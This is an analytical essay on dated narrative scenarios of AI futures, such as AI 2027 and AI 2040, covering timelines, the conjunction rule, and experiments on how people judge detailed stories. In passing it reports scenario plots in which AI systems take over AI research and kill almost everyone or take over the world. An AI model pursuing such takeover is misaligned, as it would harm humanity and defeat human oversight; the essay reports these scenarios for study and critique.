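# Dated narrative scenarios of AI futures: scope, timeline speed and plausibility

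## What a dated AI scenario is and what its writers must balance

A dated narrative scenario is a story of the future told as a sequence of events tied to particular months or years. In scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), most events are the arrival of new AI systems and what companies, governments and workers do about them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known one, has chapters with headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2025". It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems improve until they take over AI research. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the systems kill almost everyone in 2030 and another in which they turn out to share their makers' goals.

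A few terms help in comparing such stories. A scenario's scope is the places, institutions and subjects whose development it describes. A background assumption is something the writer takes as given about the rest of the world. The timeline is the set of dates when AI reaches stated milestones. Plausibility is how believable a reader finds the story, which can differ from how probable it is.

### Six scenarios, 2021 to 2026

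- August 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) came out more than a year before ChatGPT. It is a year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026.
- April 2025: Kokotajlo had meanwhile joined OpenAI, left it, and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. With four co-authors he published AI 2027 as the promised sequel.
- July 2025: Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, set out five futures with two endings each for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.
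- February 2026: Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), known as the Citrini memo, takes the form of an investment memo from June 2028. It looks back on an economic collapse that began because AI worked so well.
- June 2026: Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, follow two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031 while Europe loses its say over its own future.
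- July 2026: in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the central proposal as a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

The six scenarios are not independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of them, Daan Juijn co-wrote two others, and *Europe 2031* thanks Kokotajlo's group and credits *AI 2027* with introducing the format.

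### Forecasts, scenario sets and fiction

A forecast is a statement about the future that carries a probability, or that someone can later score as right or wrong. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland estimated a 10% chance that coding would be automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. A story has no good way to express that range, because the writer has to pick one path. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* notes that nobody can comfortably write that the United States nationalizes advanced AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot.

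A scenario can still contain forecasts that anyone can check, whatever they think of the story. AI 2027, for example, predicted in its notes that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

Foresight scenarios are an older tool of government and business planning, and they come in sets. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, says the method's common feature is testing a strategy against several plausible futures. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is typical. For the first version, in 2023, officials took five large uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse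 and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties and again five futures, and it does not estimate how likely any of them is.

The omission matters because planners choose a set of scenarios for its usefulness. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios in a similar way, from nine yes-or-no questions. Its researchers left out futures in which anyone can freely download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they thought these less relevant to policymakers, not because they thought them unlikely. The share of gloomy endings in such a set is therefore not evidence of how likely a gloomy future is. The Centre's set is also a hybrid, since each scenario has dated headings, much like AI 2027.

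Dated scenarios are harder to separate from fiction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the Citrini memo as a "self-published work of fiction" that had partly caused a fall in the stock market. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. *Europe 2031* has invented protagonists and reads like a novella, but its writers say they do not mean to use fiction to avoid criticism.

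Kokotajlo's own test for separating a scenario from fiction is the order in which it was written. He observed in 2021 that most stories are written backwards, with the author arranging events to reach a known ending. He instead wrote 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. The AI 2027 team also worked forward, then scrapped the result and did it again. By this test, though, the scenario's second, happier ending is closer to fiction than the rest. In the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, the team admits that they were trying to reach a good outcome in that ending, and that this made it harder to write.

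### Scope, speed and plausibility

A scenario writer has to decide how much of the world to cover, how fast AI advances in it, and how to keep the scenario believable. Each decision constrains the others, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a writer describes one accounting firm in Dublin, where AI takes over the auditing of company accounts by 2034. The law requires a licensed human to sign each audit. Eight years is long enough for a parliament to change such a law, so the writer can mention the change in half a sentence as a background assumption, and few readers will object. If the writer moves the takeover to 2028, parliament has to act within two years, over the protests of the accountants, and the change needs more explanation. The writer could widen the scope and follow the bill through parliament, but this would add several pages of new claims, any of which may be wrong. The writer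 could instead leave the law alone and have a few exhausted partners sign thousands of audits they have not read, but then the firm keeps some of its people, which changes the story. The writer could also give up the 2028 date.

While drafting AI 2040, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in the story before either had automated coding. A robust agreement needs technology for checking that the other side is complying, and much of that technology did not exist. So the team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They say this also changed their view of what governments should do first.

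Speed is the hardest of these choices to revise late. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland explained that the team could easily adjust AI 2027's figures for computing power. Moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text, and they made few such changes. A scenario writer who changes his mind about the date is tempted to leave it alone, because he would have to redo whole chapters where a forecaster would only edit a number.

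Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to be right as a whole. Lifland said the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at the level of detail they wanted, knowing that many particulars were unlikely. For instance, the AIs in the story needed a specific goal, and the one the team chose had, as he recalled, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But a writer who always picks the most likely next event ends up with a future in which nothing strange ever happens, unlike real history. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably has too few strange events, though he concedes that each additional one would have given critics something to mock.

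A review of AI 2040 in the newsletter Faster, Please! argues that a reader may dismiss a whole scenario over one plainly absurd key premise, just as a jury may disregard everything said by a witness who lied about one material fact. That seems fair only if the scenario's ending depends on the premise, and readers often cannot tell whether it does. The AI Futures Project lists this difficulty among the weaknesses of the scenario format and recommends footnotes and supplements as a partial remedy.

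### What the writers want from the form

One aim of a dated scenario is to make claims definite enough to check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors complain that talk about the future is usually vague, and hope that concrete predictions, with public disagreement from others, will let people judge years later who was right. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected reality to diverge from his story, and asked anyone who held that against him to produce an equally detailed trajectory, also written in 2021, that did better. This is a reasonable way to compare forecasters, but it is less useful to an official deciding how far to rely on a scenario, who needs to know how often such stories come true at all.

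Another aim is to find out what the writer does not understand. *What 2026 looks like* includes a plea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, asking someone to write down, year by year, how the world gets to very powerful AI. He could not construct a consistent version himself, except for an extremely fast one. Kokotajlo found the exercise humbling. At several points he kept an event he thought implausible because he could think of nothing better. The AI Futures Project later used the method to test policy proposals. Writing out a strategy of beating China to advanced AI, for example, shows that the strategy leaves open what America would do with a one-year lead.

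It is less clear how much a failed draft proves. The AI 2027 team tried for some time to write an ending in which the world pauses for longer than a few months and solves its safety problems properly. They could not make the international politics realistic, and Lifland counts that failure as a finding. Yet the same group later published AI 2040, in which the delay lasts ten years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the new story is deliberately optimistic and assumes the government does what the team recommends. AI 2040 therefore does not resolve the political obstacle that stopped the earlier draft.

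Writers also want to engage their audience. Lifland said that people who would not finish an abstract argument will finish a story, and that the danger feels more real to them. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts of AI 2027 to make it more engaging. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he hoped the result would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to state specifically why they disagreed. The *Europe 2031* group wants to push Europe to act, and brought in the writer Tom Chivers to make what they call a dry scenario readable. This aim is in tension with the other two because good prose makes a future easier to believe without making it more likely.

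Stories may still be useful to officials. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that knowing only that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend combining forecasts with scenarios so that planners can ask how the course of AI would differ under different choices.

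### Whether the writers are predicting

The writers disagree openly about whether a scenario should be a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, and they reject mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope that a forecast will fulfil itself. *AI 2040*, from largely the same people, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Citrini Research calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction". The storyline of *Europe 2031* is "not meant to be a prediction", and its exact dates and events are not the point.

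Such disclaimers settle less than they seem to. The Citrini memo puts American unemployment at 10.2% in June 2028 and the stock market 38% below its peak, and readers will be able to compare both figures with the real ones then. The *Europe 2031* group wants its future to be plausible enough to take very seriously. This is a loose claim about probability, because a reader who gave the story one chance in a million would have no reason to act on it.

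### Milestones, takeoff and the year in the title

A prediction about AI needs a definite event to attach a date to, and "human-level AI" is too vague. The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI 2027 relied on a stricter predecessor, the superhuman coder, which also had to work much faster than the human staff and in far greater numbers.
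- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) marks the point at which the company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Beyond coding, this takes what the group calls research taste: choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, inside AI companies and outside them. The group's yardstick is whether the system could take over 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

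Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. AI that does research produces better AI, which then does research faster, forming a loop. In AI 2027, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. In the group's later simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the loop stalls until more computing power arrives. Two scenarios can therefore have the same date for automated coding but differ by years on later milestones.

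It also matters whether a writer has chosen the modal or the median year. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, and the median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For advanced AI, the median tends to fall later because delays could run on for decades. The title year of AI 2027 was roughly its authors' mode, while their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began but had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept the old date because it was still his most likely year and, Alexander wrote, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team at first explained the difference between the mode and the medians in a footnote, then added a note to the introduction in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

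## What probability theory says about detail, scope and dates

Two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and describe it as perhaps the most basic qualitative law of probability. Every future where the United States bans AI exports and the stock market crashes is also a future where the United States bans AI exports, so the first set cannot be larger than the second. The rule holds whether or not the two events affect each other, and it applies to one-off events as well as to repeatable ones like dice rolls.

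For a long story the cost can be steep. Suppose a scenario contains ten claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, and none of them bears on any other. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

The story in which all ten claims are right is still the most likely one. There are 1,024 possible combinations of right and wrong claims, and no other combination reaches 11%. But on average two of the ten claims fail, so a story built from the most likely events has too few surprises, as Lifland said of AI 2027. Adding surprises would not clearly help. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that any particular strange event would probably not happen either.

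### Details that share a cause

Independence is a poor assumption for most AI scenarios. If AI advances quickly, companies will probably spend more on data centres, governments will probably take more interest, and programmers will probably have a harder time finding work. These claims tend to be true or false together, so a detailed story is much more probable than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

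Let fast progress have a probability of 0.5. Let each of ten claims have a 0.95 chance of holding if progress is fast and a 0.3 chance if it is slow. Taken alone, each claim has this probability:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.625

Someone who multiplies that figure by itself ten times gets 0.009, or about 1%. The right calculation treats the two kinds of world separately:

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

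So the story has about a 30% chance, more than thirty times the naive figure. The difference arises because each claim that comes true is evidence of fast progress, which makes the next claim more likely. The first claim has a 62.5% chance. If it comes true, the probability of fast progress rises from 50% to 76%, and the second claim then has a 79% chance. If each claim in turn comes true, the third has an 89% chance, the fourth 93%, and the rest approach 95%. Multiplying these ten probabilities gives the 30%.

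The same dependence means that only about three of the ten claims will hold if progress turns out slow. It also makes ten correct predictions from such a story less impressive than they look, because most of them follow from one good guess about speed.

Critics who multiply the probabilities of a detailed scenario's stages sometimes forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets had him at 74%. A candidate who has passed four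 stages is probably stronger than Silver first assumed, and the later probabilities should have reflected that. Yudkowsky concedes that a low initial estimate might not have been crazy, but he objects to how Silver reached it.

Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to make this correction in advance. When they imagine that the first four stages went well, they change their minds less than they would if they had watched it happen. People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten stages each have a true chance of 95%, the whole sequence has a 60% chance, but someone who gives each stage 70% will put it at 3%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by listing more stages.

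Several readers disliked the word "fallacy", and they had a point, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. The error is in the probabilities people assign to the stages. Bad estimates can also make an outcome look too likely. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance will conclude that the disaster has about a 65% chance.

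Yudkowsky had earlier given a warning that sounds like the opposite of this one but is compatible with it. In *Burdensome Details* he imagines a futurist describing a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, and he asks how the futurist knows it will be China. Evidence that such a war is possible doesn't support that detail. A reader should discount a story for every detail in it, but the size of each discount depends on how likely the detail is given the rest of the story.

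### Leaving a subject open and silently fixing it

A scenario that covers less of the world contains fewer claims, but whether this avoids the effect of the conjunction rule depends on how the writer treats the subjects left out.

A writer can leave a detail open so that the story is compatible with any outcome. In AI 2027, AI becomes the American administration's second-highest priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the top priority is whatever crisis is current, such as an arms buildup around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or domestic upheaval. The probability of this version is the sum over all the possible crises, so it is higher than that of a story that names one. They likewise invent a Chinese company, DeepCent, to avoid choosing between DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others.

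Elsewhere the team does the reverse and picks a specific detail to make the story concrete. In the scenario, the American government funds its collaboration with the leading AI company through a particular kind of defence contract, though the team says it is not at all confident that this is the most likely arrangement. The detail makes the story as written less probable but hardly affects the ending, because another kind of contract would work just as well. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of such details shows only that this exact path is unlikely. The same outcome may still be quite likely when every path to it is counted.

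Silently fixing a subject is different. Here the story depends on one particular outcome in the outside world, and the writer does not mention it. Suppose a scenario about Ireland has a 60% chance of coming true if American companies keep selling their best models to Europe and no war interrupts the supply of chips. Suppose that this outside world itself has a 30% chance. Then:

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

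The story has an 18% chance of coming true in the world its author had in mind. A reader who sees only the Irish events and finds them sensible may put it at 60%. This mistake is closely related to the base rate fallacy, which the university course notes *Lecture 8* define as weighting specific information too heavily and forgetting the bigger picture.

The Irish events could also happen if the assumption about the outside world fails, which raises their overall probability. If they have a 10% chance in that case, their overall probability is 25%. If they have a 60% chance there too, the overall probability is 60%, and the writer has in effect left the outside world open. A reader can test any omission by asking whether the events in the story would still happen if the missing subject went differently. The text alone doesn't show whether a subject is open or fixed, because it goes unmentioned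 either way.

OpenBrain, the invented American company in AI 2027, leaves open which real company leads but still assumes that there is one clear leader. The MIRI essay disputes that assumption, arguing that the top American companies are much closer together.

The US Energy Information Administration publishes energy projections that assume no change in technology or policy and leave out events such as oil boycotts and revolutions. Some such event is almost sure to happen within ten or twenty years. *Scenarios* (2018), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, therefore calls the projections lousy as predictions but useful as a baseline for working out how much a given shock would change.

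That use requires readers to know the baseline's assumptions. Stating an assumption does not raise the 18% in the Irish example, but it lets readers supply their own figure for the outside world. Disclosure will usually be incomplete, though. Climateer's *Never Trust a Projection* points out that even the people making a projection may not be aware of all their assumptions.

### Why the most likely date comes early

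The modal date for advanced AI tends to come before the median because the distribution of possible waits has a long right tail. One reason for the tail, according to the MIRI essay, is that a hardware breakthrough could speed progress up somewhat, but a war or firm regulation could slow it much more.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, is a common way to model this. In it, a wait of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as a wait of less than half the median. Take a median of 4 years and a spread, σ, of 0.8, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The mode is then:

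4 × e^(−σ²) = 4 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 2.1 years

A writer with these beliefs who dates the event at the mode puts it almost two years before their own median, and gives it only a 21% chance of arriving that early. This is close to Alexander's description of AI 2027, in Astral Codex Ten, as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, but the match depends on σ. If σ were 0.4, the mode would be 3.4 years and the story would be only slightly fast.

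Choosing the mode over the median as the date for an event gains the writer little probability. In the original example, the twelve months centred on the mode have a 17% chance of containing the event, compared with 12% for the twelve months centred on the median. Neither date is likely to be right, and the mode, which is earlier, misleads readers more about when to expect the event.

Writing a story step by step can widen the gap. Suppose AI has to pass through four stages in turn, each with a median duration of one year and the same spread of 0.8. The most likely duration of each stage is a little over six months, so a scenario that uses this figure for every stage will reach the end in 2.1 years. If the four durations are independent, the median for the whole sequence is about 5 years, and the chance of finishing within 2.1 years is about 2%. If a single factor sets the pace of all four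 stages, so that they speed up or slow down in proportion, the median is 4 years and the chance is back to 21%.

Kokotajlo's first scenario seems to have drifted in this way. A version of *What 2026 looks like* appeared under a title that called it his median future. He wrote in a later comment on it that his median date for advanced AI had then been about 2029, but following the story had led him to have AI take over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. The comparison is loose, because a takeover is not the same milestone as advanced AI, and he expected the most extreme changes to come around 2028 or 2029. Strictly, a whole story cannot be a median, because a median requires outcomes that can be put in order, and histories of the world, unlike dates, cannot be.

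### Whether a scenario stands for a family of futures

Scenario writers know the conjunction rule and have an answer to it. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, and that he never meant to express confidence in every part of it. On this view, a scenario represents a family of similar futures, and readers should judge the probability of that family.

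This is mathematically sound, because a family of futures is at least as probable as any one member. But the family's probability depends on how similar a future must be to count as a member. For the ten earlier claims, each with a 62.5% chance, the table below compares the case where they are independent with the case where they all depend on fast progress.

| Claims that must hold | Independent | Dependent on fast progress |
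|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 1% | 30% |
| At least 9 | 6% | 46% |
| At least 8 | 21% | 50% |
| At least 7 | 45% | 50% |

If the claims are independent, the probability depends almost entirely on the cut-off, and a writer could defend any figure from 1% to 45%. If they share a cause, the figure soon settles at 50%, the probability of fast progress. The defence works much better when the claims share a cause, but the details then matter less, because a reader who accepts the family has accepted little more than the premise that AI will advance quickly.

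Dates raise the same difficulty. In the lognormal example, a story that uses the mode as its date has a 17% chance of being right to within six months, 32% to within a year and 51% to within two years, and the whole story covers only five years.

Someone then has to decide whether a prediction came true. In the 2021 story, AI-powered propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that if the division between the social networks X and Bluesky had gone further, he would have felt that he had predicted it correctly. Collier objected that in the story AI caused the split. Kokotajlo did count this prediction as a failure, but the exchange shows that two well-informed people can judge the same event differently, since Kokotajlo looked at the outcome and Collier also considered the cause.

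Judges who are sympathetic to a scenario can score it more generously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", an AI model made by Anthropic. He may be right, but "something like" doesn't specify how close the match must be, so whether the prediction counts is left to his judgment.

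Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the AI 2040 team gives its plan "or something like it" a 5–20% chance of happening. The plan rests on four principles: delaying superintelligence, making AI research transparent, spreading the technology widely, and keeping progress reversible. If America and China agreed to a delay but kept their research secret, one forecaster might count that as "something like it" and another might not, so both could say 10% and mean different events. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, so the probability that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe is about 4–17%.

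Writers could remove most of this ambiguity by stating in advance which of the story's claims must come true for a future to count as a match, how far the dates may slip, and which outsider will judge. Kokotajlo has challenged his critics to write an equally detailed rival story. Comparing the two would avoid the need for a cut-off, but it would not give a probability for either.

### How strong the correlations are

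The arithmetic above requires knowing how strongly the details of a story depend on one another, and probability theory does not supply that. As Tversky and Kahneman explain, the theory only constrains how probabilities relate to each other, and people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event. If ten claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from zero, if at least one is false in every possible future, to 80%, if they are always true or false together. It is 11% if the claims are independent.

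Three readers could agree that fast progress has a 50% chance and that each of the ten claims has a 62.5% chance, and still disagree about how likely the whole story is. The first thinks each claim has a 95% chance if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, which gives the whole story a 30% chance. The second estimates 80% and 45%, which gives 5%. The third thinks speed matters less and estimates 70% and 55%, which gives 1.5%. All three calculations are correct. To find out whose estimate is closest, they would need evidence about how companies, governments and markets behave when AI advances quickly.

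## Experiments on how people judge detailed stories about the future

Adding a plausible cause to a story can make people rate the whole story as more likely, although under the conjunction rule an added event can never raise a story's probability. Tversky and Kahneman tested professionals for this error in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high.

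The forecasters also answered a question about oil. A few months earlier, 245 Canadian students had answered one about a flood. Again, each person saw only one version.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
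| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. All three differences are statistically significant but small in absolute terms. Participants chose from nine options, with 0.1% and 0.5% next to each other, so the invasion moved the typical forecast by about one option.

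Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely a result is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations seems fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and this raises the estimate for the whole story. They suspect the effect was weaker for the oil question because people who imagine a large fall in consumption already think of a price rise.

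Adding a cause therefore seems to make a story more believable mainly when readers would not have thought of the cause themselves. In another experiment, students ranked the likelihood of several possible findings about a businessman under police investigation. In one group, the findings included that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. The share rose to 50% in a group whose version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive has this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own and does not come to mind unprompted. Scenario writers look for events with the same qualities. Including one gives readers useful information but also makes them more likely to overestimate the story's likelihood.

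People more often mistake a longer statement for the more probable one when its details are related. When students compared "Mr. F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% called the longer statement more probable. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different person, Mr. G. The error is much rarer still when the details clash.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. Besides warning of the conjunction error, they argued that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. If this is right, the same bias should make fast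 AI timelines more persuasive than slow ones. A writer can narrate rapid progress as a series of successes, but a delay has many possible causes, and a story about any one of them looks far-fetched.

### Whether people misread the question

The best-known objection is that people in these experiments understand the question differently from the experimenters. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) develop this objection in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* for Tversky and Kahneman's most famous problem. Participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

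In everyday language, "probable" can also mean plausible or credible. People normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, and Linda's biography would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. So they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the biography relevant. A feminist bank teller is arguably the more plausible character, and someone who answers in that sense has made no mathematical mistake.

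Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then had them explain the word "probability" to an imagined participant who spoke little German. Fifteen students violated the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation of the word. Across all 18 students, only seven of the 39 explanations were mathematical. The sample is small, and the students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have chosen a meaning that suited their answer.

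The objection does not account for everything Tversky and Kahneman found. In one version of the heart attack problem, they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves treat "percentage" as a mathematical term, yet 65% of 147 students gave a higher figure for the second. Both sides agree that the error becomes much rarer when people estimate absolute numbers. Another experiment avoided the word "probability" by asking students to choose a sequence of colours to bet on for a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and the other was the same sequence with a green added. The longer sequence can never come up without the shorter one, but 63% of 59 students preferred the longer one.

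The objection is weaker still against the Istanbul result. The forecasters answered on a percentage scale, and they had not read a biography that would be irrelevant if the question were mathematical. Each forecaster saw only one version, so the longer version could not lead anyone to read the shorter one as a break in relations *without* an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman admit that such a contrast may have distorted one of their earlier studies, where people may have understood "teacher" to exclude physical education teachers.

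Some forecasters may still have misread the question in another way, estimating how likely a break would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland. A minority could have raised the average this much. If about a quarter of the group had answered 25% to that question and everyone else had answered 0.14%, the geometric mean would be 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman do not think people deliberately substituted one question for the other, but the averages alone do not rule it out.

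This matters less for scenarios than it seems. Someone who finishes a long story and thinks "yes, that's how it would end" has judged the ending as if everything before it had happened. If they remember that judgment as the ending's overall probability, they have made the error in practice, even if a psychologist would call it something else.

The experiment also cannot show which group was wrong. The two averages are inconsistent, but the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the lower average was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence of whether estimates below 1% were accurate.

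### Experts who imagined many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had some of them work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. These experts had to imagine each future and give it a probability, so the results apply more to people who write scenarios than to people who read them.

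Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first judged only whether Quebec would secede, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then judged a larger set of specific futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Those probabilities added up to 158% on average.

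The effect was strongest among the experts who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs in the rest of the study, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209%. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was larger for specialists than for people outside the field and larger for scenarios of change than for continuations of the status quo. More detail also made the problem worse. *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports that foxes who specialized in the topic were the worst affected. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odd possibilities, which kept their estimates down.

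Many people who write AI scenarios can fairly be described as open-minded specialists imagining dramatic change in their own field, so they may be more likely than their readers to overrate what they have imagined. This is an inference, since Tetlock did not study writers. Kokotajlo is a possible counterexample, because his median date moved later while he was working on AI 2027.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% does not correct the distortion. Suppose an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. She then considers six ways it could break up and gives each a 10% chance, but keeps the chance of its staying together at 80%. The total is now 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 leaves a 43% chance of a break-up, more than double her original figure, although she has learned only that a break-up could happen in several ways. If she had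 instead considered six ways for the country to stay together, her estimate of a break-up might have fallen.

According to LeCompte, when Tetlock's experts saw that their numbers did not add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given during the exercise. Collins reports that this shift lowered the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

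The loss of accuracy is less certain than the faulty sums. LeCompte calls the evidence for it limited, and that evidence comes from exercises on only two countries. Bet On It reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but at least one of these events, Quebec's secession, came close. Voters there rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so it was not clearly foolish for a forecaster to take secession more seriously after the exercise.

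Scenario exercises did help with hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's past forecasts as more accurate than they were. When experts reconsidered the conditions at the time, their memories moved part of the way back towards their actual forecasts. Their probabilities again added up to well over 100% when they imagined alternative histories instead.

### A trial of scenario training

Tetlock later helped to run a much larger test, in which forecasters learned either to think in scenarios or to reason with probabilities. It was part of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training,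 probability training or no training. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

Each kind of training took about 45 minutes:

- Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, build incoherent scenarios or give a complete set of outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one.
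- Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average estimates from several sources, and extend existing trends. It warned against overconfidence and against looking only for evidence that supports one's view.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. On a yes-or-no question, someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, and someone who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

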